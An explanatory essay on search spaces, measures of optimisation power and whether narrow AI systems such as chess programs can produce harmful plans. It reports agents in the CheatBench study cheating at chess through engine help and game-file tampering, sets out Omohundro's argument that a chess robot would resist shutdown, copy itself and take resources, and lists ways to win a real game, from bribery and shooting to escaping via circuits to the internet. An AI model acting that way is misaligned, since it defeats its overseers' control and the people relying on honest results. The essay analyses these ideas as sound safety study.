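# Search space, compute and generalisation: when narrow AI systems can produce harmful plans

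## Search, objectives and narrow systems

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by search. They compare candidates and keep those that score well on some measure. A chess program compares moves, a navigation app compares routes, and the procedure that trains a neural network compares settings of the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers. More computing power, or compute, usually lets a search consider more candidates, so people concerned with AI safety ask what a much stronger search might find, and whether even a system with one modest task could produce a harmful plan.

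AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it picks a move. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program then simulates many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one. In chess, its only possible actions are the legal moves of the player's pieces. It outputs a legal move whether it has 40 milliseconds per move, the baseline in the paper's chart of playing strength, or 1,500 times as long, the full minute per move it had in its match games. Offering a bribe is not one of its possible actions, although people have argued about whether a strong enough chess search would necessarily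 be limited to moves on the board.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents play chess and lets them operate the computer on which the game runs. These agents are language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, equipped with tools for acting on a computer. The agent plays White from a winning position, and the instructions describe the game as part of a tournament between models meant to evaluate its chess. It has an hour, six resets, and tools for making moves, using files and sending requests to other programs. A configuration file gives the address of a service that can rank moves. A valid edit to the files that hold the game can alter play.

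Phan and colleagues count an agent as cheating if it tries to get help from an engine or to write to the game's or the opponent's files, even if the attempt fails. The instructions do not explicitly forbid engine help, but such a tournament plainly implies that it is not allowed. Across chess and a similar set-up for Go, the cheating rates of nine agents ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

The contrast may not be due to power alone, because the two systems differ in several ways. AlphaZero can only move pieces and learned from chess games alone, while the agent can write to files and uses a language model whose training text covers computers, tournaments and cheating. Whether a system becomes more dangerous as its search grows is a separate question from what a narrowly trained system does in situations it was not trained for. A system might stay harmless however long it searches but go wrong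 in the first unfamiliar situation it meets, or it might handle unfamiliar situations safely but become dangerous with more search.

### Search spaces and objectives

A search space is the set of candidates from which a search selects, such as moves, plans or programs. *Simulating Non Stationary Operators in Search Algorithms* (2014) defines an optimisation problem as a pair (S, f), where S is the search space and f is an objective function that assigns a real number to every member of S. The goal is to find a member with a high score, or a low one if f is to be minimised.

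Suppose a driver can take one of three routes from home to the station. The motorway takes 24 minutes, the ring road 22, and a lane past a school 19. S is the set of three routes, f is the travel time in minutes, and the search returns the lane because it has the lowest f.

Real route planners search sets of paths too large to list. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a network of about 200 million points, each representing a road segment, with links for the turns a driver may make. If paths can include loops, there are infinitely many between two places. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, finds the best one by extending partial routes segment by segment, without listing the complete ones. A search space can therefore be far larger than the set of candidates a program examines one at a time.

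A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as the turns on a route. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation, so a driving policy would specify a turn at every junction, including junctions the driver reached by mistake. A search can look for either plans or policies. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is useful because it keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training fits the definition because it searches through a network's possible parameters, and planning fits because it searches through possible plans. A trained network that plans therefore involves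 two searches, which happen at different times and may have different objectives.

The objective is also hard to specify, because drivers care about more than travel time, which is easy to measure. In the Google Maps paper, their other concerns include distance, hills, safety, scenery and the state of the road. The true objective is what the designers want, in this case routes that suit drivers. The proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that the system is trained or told to maximise, such as a short travel time predicted from past traffic. In the paper's worldwide test, ranking routes by predicted time alone picked the exact route the traveller had driven in 39 per cent of cases. Ranking them by scores inferred from earlier trips raised that to 50 per cent. These scores are a better proxy, but they still differ from the true objective because they are based on routes people drove with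 a navigation app running, which are only evidence of what people would like.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called a reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as getting high reward by exploiting that mismatch. In a looser sense, reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that fails the true one, which also covers systems that were simply told what to maximise. A system can meet this looser definition without intention or understanding. An agent that wins its chess tournament by consulting an engine meets it, and arguably so does a route planner that sends a stream of cars past a school to save three minutes, although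 nothing in the planner represents the school.

### Permitted, modelled and effective options

People use "what the system can do" to mean at least three different things. The literature has no settled names for them, so the labels that follow are ad hoc.

*Permitted options* are the outputs that a system's rules or interface allow. For the route planner, these are unbroken sequences of road segments joined by allowed turns, so it cannot output a request to close the motorway. "Permitted" does not imply moral approval. An agent that writes to the game file uses a permitted option because the tool accepts the instruction, even though any arbiter would disqualify the agent.

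*Modelled options* are the outputs and consequences that the system's search can represent and compare. A simple route planner can compare one car's journey of 19 minutes on the lane with 22 on the ring road. It has no variable for noise outside the school or for what happens to the lane if it gives a thousand drivers the same advice.

*Effective options* are everything that the system's outputs or operation can cause in the world, whether or not anyone foresaw it. *You Can Get There From Here*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the effect of navigation apps on Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, a road too narrow in places for two cars to pass. The lane carries 125 to 150 vehicles on a typical day, but whenever traffic stalled on the nearby interstate, the apps sent some 600 drivers down it, including lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles grounded and had to be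 towed, which caused further delays. The town eventually made the lane one-way. Every instruction the apps gave was an ordinary route, and the blockage came from the combined effect of many such routes.

Effects of this kind can extend across a city. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and other providers. When every driver followed the advice, traffic used up to 14 per cent fewer road segments than when no one did. In heavy traffic in Rome, four of the services raised carbon dioxide emissions above the level without navigation advice once enough drivers followed them. The providers' algorithms are not public, and the researchers assume that each request returns the best route for that trip alone. If so, the services' effective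 options include citywide traffic patterns, but their algorithms do not compare those patterns when choosing a route.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a street trial in which Google picked roughly 100 congested road segments in each of ten American cities and, on alternating days, made its route planner penalise them. Under 2 per cent of trips got a different route. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and 0.35 per cent across all the segments affected, for drivers with the app and without it. The engineers did the reasoning about congestion, while the planner went on comparing routes with the penalties included.

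The three sets do not fit neatly inside one another. If a flood has washed away a bridge that is still on the map, the route across it is permitted and modelled, but no car can complete it. A planner might also have a travel time for a road that its rules exclude, so the road is modelled but not permitted. Communications of the ACM notes that during the 2017 wildfires around Los Angeles, some apps detected empty roads and directed drivers into danger. Those routes were permitted, and the planners had compared them without accounting for the fires.

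*Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) treats the search space of an agent with tools as the courses of action it can reach in practice, so a failing tool or a short memory shrinks the space. This concept falls somewhere between permitted and effective options, and it depends on how well the tools and memory work as well as on the rules.

### Training compute and compute at use

The phrase "a chess engine with a thousand times more compute" is ambiguous because it could refer to training compute, which is spent on learning, or compute at use, which is spent on searching, sampling or reasoning once the system is trained. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 of a newer type to adjust the network. The trained program played its matches on a single machine with four chips. It examined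 about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, and compensated by using its trained network to choose which lines to follow.

Training and search are not always separate. AlphaZero also searched during training, using simulation to choose moves in its practice games, and that search counts as training compute because its purpose was learning. The two are easier to separate in the Google Maps system, which does heavy computation in advance to work out a weight for each road segment, then stores the weights. Answering a driver's request needs only a fast search over them.

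A common way to use more compute when running language-model agents is to have them try again. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes running a system N times and keeping the highest-scoring attempt, which raises the reported score without changing the agents or tools. Because that score comes from a proxy, the paper separates how a system searches within its budget from how far the proxy is from true quality. The paper also defines the set of action sequences that a system can reach within a given budget. That set can grow with the budget, but the permitted options stay the same unless somebody changes the rules or the interface.

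### Two senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow by interface, if its permitted options cover one restricted domain, or narrow by training task, if it was trained on only one task. AlphaZero is narrow in both senses. The algorithm was general enough for three games, but the researchers trained a separate copy for each, and the chess copy can only move chess pieces.

A system can have broad training and a narrow interface, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests whether language models can name the single best move in a given position, and the grader checks only that move. During the test, a model with very broad training has an interface about as narrow as AlphaZero's. The opposite case would be a program trained only to play chess, with its outputs connected to a computer's command line. The interface would permit almost any action, but the program's training would not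 have prepared it for any of them.

The distinction matters because the two claims need different evidence. To check whether an interface keeps a system harmless, one can list the outputs it allows and ask what they can cause. This kind of narrowness comes in degrees and is easy to overestimate. The CheatBench chess agents had no web browser and could not run shell commands, but file access and network requests still gave them a way to cheat. Checking a claim about narrow training requires putting the trained system in new situations and observing what it does, because a list of outputs is not enough.

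### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training ends before use begins, which makes the shift easy to locate. In practice the shift can be gradual, and the system can help cause it. For example, travel times estimated when few drivers used navigation apps may be wrong once nearly everybody uses them, because the apps change which routes drivers take.

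Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward each time it reaches a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that has learned to reach doors earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach red things. If the agent is then put in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the blue door, go just as skilfully to the red objects, or fail to navigate at all because the colours are unfamiliar.

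## How optimisation power is measured, and what the size of the space does to the number

Anyone who argues that a stronger search is more dangerous needs a way to say how strong a search is. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*, and later attempts mostly start from it. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and some way to count them. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved (including that one), divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2. If there are N possible outcomes and M of them are at least as good as the outcome x, then

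OP(x) = −log₂(M / N) = log₂(N / M)

and the unit is the bit. For the second best of eight outcomes, M is 2 and N is 8, so the share is a quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best of the eight would score 3 bits and the fourth best 1. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. A one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits, and matching it by random draws would take about a million tries on average. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because most optimisation produces results far rarer than that. For example, it would take many more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

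If there are N possible outcomes, the score can be at most log₂ N bits. A chess program choosing among 32 legal moves can score at most 5 bits for its choice, whether it runs for 40 milliseconds or a minute.

Logarithms also make scores add up across independent tasks, so a system's total can rise without the system becoming any stronger. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, only one of which is the solution. Solving it once scores 3 bits, and solving it again brings the total to 6. The reader suggested calling the running total the optimisation *pressure* that a system has exerted, and keeping *power* for what it can be expected to achieve each time.

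### A combination lock

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, and one of them opens the door. If each code is an outcome and all the wrong codes are equally bad, entering the right code is a one-in-10,000 result, or 13.3 bits of optimisation power, and entering a wrong code is zero bits.

Suppose the owner fits a five-digit lock. If every digit matters, the right code is one in 100,000 and scores 16.6 bits, although the burglar gets the same open door. If the fifth digit has no effect, ten codes open the door and the score is 13.3 bits again. If the last two digits have no effect, the score is lower than the original lock's, even though the code is longer.

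| Lock | Possible codes | Codes that open it | Score for opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits, all matter | 10,000 | 1 | 13.3 bits |
| Five digits, all matter | 100,000 | 1 | 16.6 bits |
| Five digits, last one ignored | 100,000 | 10 | 13.3 bits |
| Five digits, last two ignored | 100,000 | 100 | 10.0 bits |

So the score depends on the share of outcomes that are good enough, and the size of the space matters only through that share.

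A result also gets the same score however it was produced. A burglar who opens the lock gets 13.3 bits whether he guesses the code first time, tries 9,000 wrong codes first or bribes the caretaker for it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) accounts for luck by averaging over an action's possible outcomes. A single random guess at the four-digit code then averages about 0.001 bits, while entering a known code gets the full 13.3.

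Averaging does not separate intelligence from inside information. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, which gives him more optimisation power than Einstein without making him any cleverer. That may be acceptable if we want to measure what a system can bring about, but it makes the number a poor guide to how well the system searches.

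### What counts as an outcome

Someone who cares only about the door could count two outcomes, open and shut, instead of counting the lock's codes. A burglar who gets in has then exerted 1 bit of optimisation power. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post gave a more extreme case, an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can exert only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a vast power station around a star so that it can keep checking that the coin is gone.

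A low score does not rule out enormous side effects, because the count covers only how the outcome ranks in the system's preferences. Counting codes measures selection among permitted options, which are the outputs the lock accepts. Counting states of the building, or of the world, comes closer to measuring selection among effective options. Figures from the two kinds of count cannot be compared with each other.

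Continuous quantities bring a similar problem, because the same outcome and the same preference can get different scores depending on which quantity is treated as equally likely to take any value. Suppose a farmer wants the largest possible square field, with sides of up to 10 metres, and gets one with sides of 9 metres. If all side lengths are equally likely, a tenth of the possibilities are at least as good, and the score is 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, 19 per cent are at least as good, because the field covers 81 of a possible 100 square metres, and the score is 2.4 bits.

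Some search spaces are infinite. A programmer looking for the shortest program that performs a task has infinitely many candidates, and she does not know how much of the space she will have to search until she finds it. Counting does not work here, because any finite number of good programs is a zero share of an infinite total. A reader proposed using a Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight is then finite and the logarithm can be calculated, but the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length, which someone still has to choose.

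### Size, difficulty and resources

A larger search space does not always make a problem harder. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post gives the example of compressing the human genome, which is probably equally hard whether the candidates are all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten. Similarly, if the manufacturer has printed the fifth digit on the case, the five-digit lock is no harder to open than the four-digit one, but opening it still scores 3.3 bits more.

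Feedback makes an even bigger difference. If a faulty five-digit lock clicks whenever a digit is right, a burglar can find the digits one at a time, in at most 50 tries. With a silent lock, the burglar may need 100,000. Opening either lock counts as 16.6 bits of optimisation, because only one of the 100,000 combinations works.

A reader named Toby made this point to Yudkowsky with two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits that are either all ones or all zeros. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the ten million digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but writing a program that composes songs is much harder.

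In an exchange that he and Toby repeated under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the answer at once. A searcher that could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find the first task harder. To capture the ease that people notice, he suggested asking how hard it is to find a program that solves the task. Another reader objected that the first task would again be much easier if the tester graded each string on a scale from bad to good and the searcher could learn from the grades. That seems right, and it means that the bit score matches difficulty only for a searcher that learns nothing from its failures.

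A comment under *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, makes the same objection with two standard computing problems. Finding what to add to a known number to reach a required total takes one subtraction. Finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true is hard, and no known method is always fast. If the problems are sized so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, the bit measure gives a pocket calculator the same score as a machine that could solve the logical problem.

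The formula also has no term for time, memory or money. Critics in the same discussion complained that exhaustive search, which tries everything, therefore gets the highest possible score. Armstrong answered that limits on resources affect the score through the outcome. An AI that faces destruction in a year and spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search has achieved nothing, so it scores zero.

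If the guard returns in an hour, a burglar who tries codes in order at one a second has a 36 per cent chance of opening the four-digit lock and a 3.6 per cent chance with five digits. The average score is 4.8 bits for four digits and 0.6 bits for five. Armstrong accepted that scoring this way works only for a whole system, including its hardware and power supply. An algorithm on its own has no definite score.

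Yudkowsky wanted his account of intelligence to include efficiency, and had suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky admitted that it was "handwaving". His example was a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. In random search, each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries, so 80 bits would take about a trillion times as many tries as 40. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for ranking minds by what they achieve with the same resources, without giving each a single figure.

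In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong worried that bits measure how rare a solution is but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and he wrote that such an AI is not one to fear. A commenter replied that the AI may be a superb searcher working on a problem where there is almost nothing left to gain. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it confirms Armstrong's point for anyone estimating harm, who also needs to know how value is spread over the outcomes.

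### Two repairs and what they cost

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Two bits now means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance under the default. This definition works for infinite spaces, and it fits Yudkowsky's original explanation of his number as a measure of surprise, meaning how improbable the result would be without an optimiser.

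A drawback of this measure is that somebody has to specify the default. If nobody would otherwise touch the lock, the default chance of an open door is zero and the burglar's score is infinite. If the owner forgets to shut the door one day in a thousand, the score is about 10 bits. One commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the right default distribution is "the entire problem", since it requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others.

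Measured optimisation power depends heavily on whether the baseline comes from random policies or random arrangements of matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from policies, taking as its baseline the best that an agent could do with a policy containing no information about its environment or its designers' wishes. Its example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will most likely fall over and lie there. Random policies would therefore nearly always leave a robot on the floor, while random arrangements of the matter in the room would nearly always contain no robot at all. Measured against random arrangements, even a robot lying on the floor would count as a highly optimised outcome.

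An outcome that would be unlikely by chance is not always evidence of an optimiser. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes, but a reader pointed out a flaw familiar from statistics. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though the chance of doing so well without an optimiser is only 1 in 1,024.

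The second repair replaces rank with utility, a number for how good each outcome is. With utilities, we can tell whether the second best of three outcomes is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a sound measure should not change if every utility is doubled or has the same constant added to it. The proposed measure subtracts the worst outcome's utility from each outcome's utility, multiplies the result by that outcome's default probability, and adds up the products. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of this total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

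If four prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30 are equally likely and utility equals money, winning £30 is worth 2 bits by rank. By the new formula it is worth 1 bit, because £30 is half of the £60 total. Changing the unit or zero point of utility doesn't affect the new score, but the worst outcome does, even if it cannot happen. Adding a fifth "prize", a loss of £1,000 with probability zero, changes the fraction to 1,030 out of 4,060, which is worth just under 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a made-up terrible outcome as driving the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula as the post words it, the score rises towards the figure from ranking.

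The formula also gives less credit for getting the best outcome the more that outcome stands out, which is nearly the opposite of what the repair was meant to do. If the top prize is £3,000, for example, it supplies 99 per cent of the total, and winning it scores about 0.01 bits.

The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a suitable code. This gives a measure in bits, but multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the number of bits by ten. The post does not find a measure that meets all its requirements.

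### Measures that leave the count aside

*Defining optimization*, a page in the Dovetail research group's wiki, states that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. One of its hard cases is the bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues also used as an example of a non-optimiser. A cap greatly reduces the number of places where the water can end up, so a measure based on small targets may count it as an optimiser.

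*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A burglar who would still get in after a colleague reset the dials fits this definition better than one who guessed correctly once. Deciding what counts as "broad" or "small" still requires some measure of size.

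*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases its measure on behaviour. The measure is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random. A system could score well and achieve little, for example by steadily working through the codes of a lock it never opens.

Theorists sometimes describe optimisation power without a unit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents it by a number k. At k = 0, the possible states of the world keep their initial probabilities, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. This is enough to prove theorems about what happens in the limit, but it gives no way to measure k for an actual system, and it still requires a choice of initial probabilities.

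People who test AI models mostly measure the resources the models use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's score on a task changes with the money, time or amount of processed text it uses. Evaluators can then compare scores at the same level of resources, the resources needed to reach the same score, or how much each further dollar raises the score. METR notes that a score at one fixed budget is enough when the score soon levels off as resources increase, but can mislead when it keeps rising.

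METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's optimisation ability by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than the agent. The test case is a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, where each further 1 per cent of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

The clicking lock takes 50 tries to open, and the silent lock takes 100,000. Counting tries is a better way to judge how good a searcher is than counting bits. But the number of tries is specific to each task, so it gives no common scale for comparing opening a lock with writing a play.

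### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. The theorem applies to finite sets of candidates and scores, and to methods that learn about a problem only by testing candidates. It counts only tests of new candidates. If every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates has equal weight, then after any given number of tests, all methods have the same chance of having seen any given series of scores. A method that always moves towards worse candidates finds good ones as often as a method that moves towards better ones, because under this weighting the scores already seen carry no information about the rest. The theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good at chess or other problems people want to solve, since these have patterns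 that most of the problems in the average lack. Wolpert and Macready attribute the success of practical methods to how well they match the problems people use them on. They add that a pattern helps only if someone knows about it and builds it into the method. The theorem does not cover running time or methods that use the scores of partial solutions. It also does not imply that extra tests are useless, since a method that goes on testing can keep the best candidate it has found so far.

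### Three claims about larger spaces

The claim that optimisation power grows with the search space can mean that hitting the same target takes more bits in a larger space. This is true by definition if the target stays the same and all the new outcomes lie outside it, as when a combination lock gains a fifth digit that must be correct. It is false if enough of the new outcomes are also good, as when the lock ignores the fifth digit. The score for the same outcome can even fall. Adding eight better outcomes to a set of eight moves the original second best to tenth out of sixteen and lowers its score from 2 bits to about 0.7.

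Adding options to a search space cannot lower the best available score, by definition, provided that the old options remain and keep their scores. A driver whose quickest route takes 19 minutes can still take it after a new road is added to the map, whether or not the new road is quicker. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same fact for options with uncertain results: adding options to a set cannot reduce the highest expected utility in it. But a searcher may not find the best option. A burglar with an hour to try codes is less likely to open a lock with a five-digit code than one with a four-digit code. And if the score is a proxy, a higher maximum does not by itself show how the true objective changes.

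A larger search space does not imply that the searcher has become better at searching, which may be what people have in mind when they worry about dangerous systems. A burglar does not get better at guessing codes because a keypad requires a longer one, and a program trained only on chess does not learn to use a command line by being given one, although finding a single useful command would count as a great many bits. Showing that a searcher has improved requires keeping the outcomes, preferences, default and resources the same and checking whether the results get better. Giving a chess program more compute changes its resources, so if it then picks better moves from the same list, the whole system has become stronger, but the search method may be unchanged.

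## Could a chess program plan beyond the board?

A chess program given more compute still chooses from the same legal moves. Even so, one of the best-known arguments for the danger of AI uses a chess-playing machine as its example. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in a March 2008 talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

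### The robot and its off switch

The argument about the switch needs four premises:

- The robot values playing and winning chess.
- A robot that is off wins no games.
- The robot can represent someone switching it off, and the loss of games that would follow.
- The robot can do something to prevent it.

If all four are true and the robot takes whichever action best serves its goal, it will try to stay switched on, even if it has no fear of death.

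The first premise comes from Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system, which is one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The definition applies whether the system is built with neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He adds that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, so a machine that can improve itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. This may describe how a capable machine would pursue its goal, but it leaves open what the goal covers. For example, turning off a chess robot tonight sets back its goal if it values every game it will ever win, but not if it values only the present game and that game has finished.

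Omohundro points out that a robot whose goal is a high number in its internal counter of games won can raise the number without playing. He thinks designers can avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. But the off switch is also in the world, so a robot with such a goal is more likely to have a reason to guard the switch.

The second premise is true of every chess program, and even of a pocket calculator, since neither works when switched off. AlphaZero doesn't fit the third and fourth. Omohundro requires only "some ability to model the future effects" of actions, and AlphaZero does model the effects of its moves, but only as chess positions. Those positions can't represent the program being switched off, and no legal move would prevent it.

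In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the argument to a conditional: if a system aims to play good chess and will not play once it is turned off, it should try to stay on. He gives similar conditionals for collecting resources, making copies of itself, improving its algorithms and keeping its goal. "Should" here means that staying on would serve the goal. A particular machine may not be able to work this out or act on it.

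He also applies the conditionals to bacteria, insect hives and committees. A bacterium presumably has no idea of its own death, but evolution has favoured bacteria whose behaviour protects them, so selection could take the place of the third premise. AlphaZero's training also selected among settings of its network, but it did so by the results of practice games, and no setting could win more of those by keeping the machine switched on.

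### The reply from Utrecht

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) is a reply published by a research project at Utrecht University, and its argument depends on the idea of a search space. It first objects to saying that programs have goals, because people choose the search space and write the program that searches it, so the goal belongs to the people. It then sets this objection aside and allows that it can be useful to talk as if programs had goals.

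The main argument is that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which people defined it, so it is "impossible by definition" for a chess program to pursue its goal outside the game, however much computing power it has. If the search space S is the set of legal moves, the objective function f gives no score to a bribe, and a faster computer can only calculate f for more legal moves.

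This is right about AlphaZero. For other systems, it depends on what the objective measures, which may differ from what the designers had in mind. Suppose a program scores its plans by whether the game file will record a win for White. The designers meant a win on the board, but a tampered file can also record a win, so the objective extends beyond chess and gives tampering a high score. The CheatBench agents could write to files of this kind.

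Towards the end of the post, the author considers programs whose search includes tactics from outside chess. The author thinks that raising these as an objection is "begging the question", because a search that covers harmful tactics can be expected to find them. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, it would not be surprising if the drone killed its opponent.

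Omohundro and the Utrecht author agree more than the post's title suggests. Both accept that a capable search over actions in the world could turn up harmful ones, but they disagree about whether chess programs carry out such a search. Omohundro was speaking of "sufficiently powerful" systems. If that means generally intelligent ones, AlphaZero is not a counterexample, but "chess robot" is a misleading name for a general intelligence whose goal is to win at chess.

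The drone example is less clear than the author suggests. If the drone runs one program for chess and another for choosing targets, the chess search may still contain only chess moves, in which case it poses no danger to the opponent. The danger arises if a single search can compare firing a weapon with moving a knight.

The author also doubts that one can sensibly say what search space human intelligence has, since it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. This limits how far the reply can go, because an argument based on the boundaries of a search space works only if somebody can say where those boundaries are. That is much harder for a language model that answers in free text than for a chess program.

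### Logical chess and real chess

Writers on AI safety distinguish logical chess, which consists only of positions and the moves that the rules allow, from a physical game between real players. They call a domain "rich" if it meets two conditions. Its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and people cannot easily use what they know about how it works to rule out particular events. Logical chess meets the first condition because nobody can search all of it. It fails the second because its rules exclude any event that isn't a legal move, such as bribing an opponent.

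One suggested ordering of domains, from least to most rich, is logical noughts and crosses, logical chess, logical Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the whole world. On this view, noughts and crosses played against a person in the real world is a richer domain than Go treated as a purely abstract game.

A list that goes with the distinction gives ways to win a real game of chess. A player could:

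- choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, given how the opponent thinks
- annoy the opponent, or try to make the opponent's memory fail
- bribe the opponent with sweets, or with a promise to lose later games
- drug or shoot the opponent
- move the pieces while the opponent is looking away
- bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated
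- turn badly designed circuits into a radio, reach the internet and build a smarter machine there
- achieve whatever the win was for in some entirely different way.

Most of these are unavailable to AlphaZero because they are not chess moves, but the first is a chess move. A program with a model of its opponent's psychology could choose a legal move for its effect on that person, and in that sense plan beyond the board. AlphaZero learned by playing itself and had no information about people, but a program trained on one grandmaster's games might learn that player's weaknesses. This case is harmless because setting traps is a normal part of chess, but it shows that a program permitted only a few options may still model many more.

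*Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, uses noughts and crosses to illustrate the point about physical surroundings. Even a perfect program can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, unless it can, for instance, use its transistors as a radio, get on to the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch the person in the face. The entry adds that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is extremely complicated.

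That is true, but it doesn't show that a chess search takes the real world into account. A computer running the search gives off heat and faint radio waves, and these are among its effective options. But the program does not compare moves by the radio waves they produce, so more search does not push it towards moves that would send a useful signal. This changes if some process selects hardware or programs by their physical results, as in experiments with evolved circuits. Omohundro's robot needs a search that covers the room, and it doesn't get one just by being there.

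### The oracle and the grandmaster

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions, in text. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by the forum user Raemon based on a conversation with John Wentworth, argues that an oracle could be dangerous despite this narrow interface. Suppose people ask it for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth's character says that if every possible plan were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring power and resources. Most ways of doing so, the character says, are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. On this view, the danger arises in the search for a plan, before any machine acts on one.

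Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied by replacing curing cancer with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess to writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument's wording stays the same, but its conclusion is plainly false for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without taking control of anything. Ngo was willing to grant the conclusion for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer was more like that than like winning at chess.

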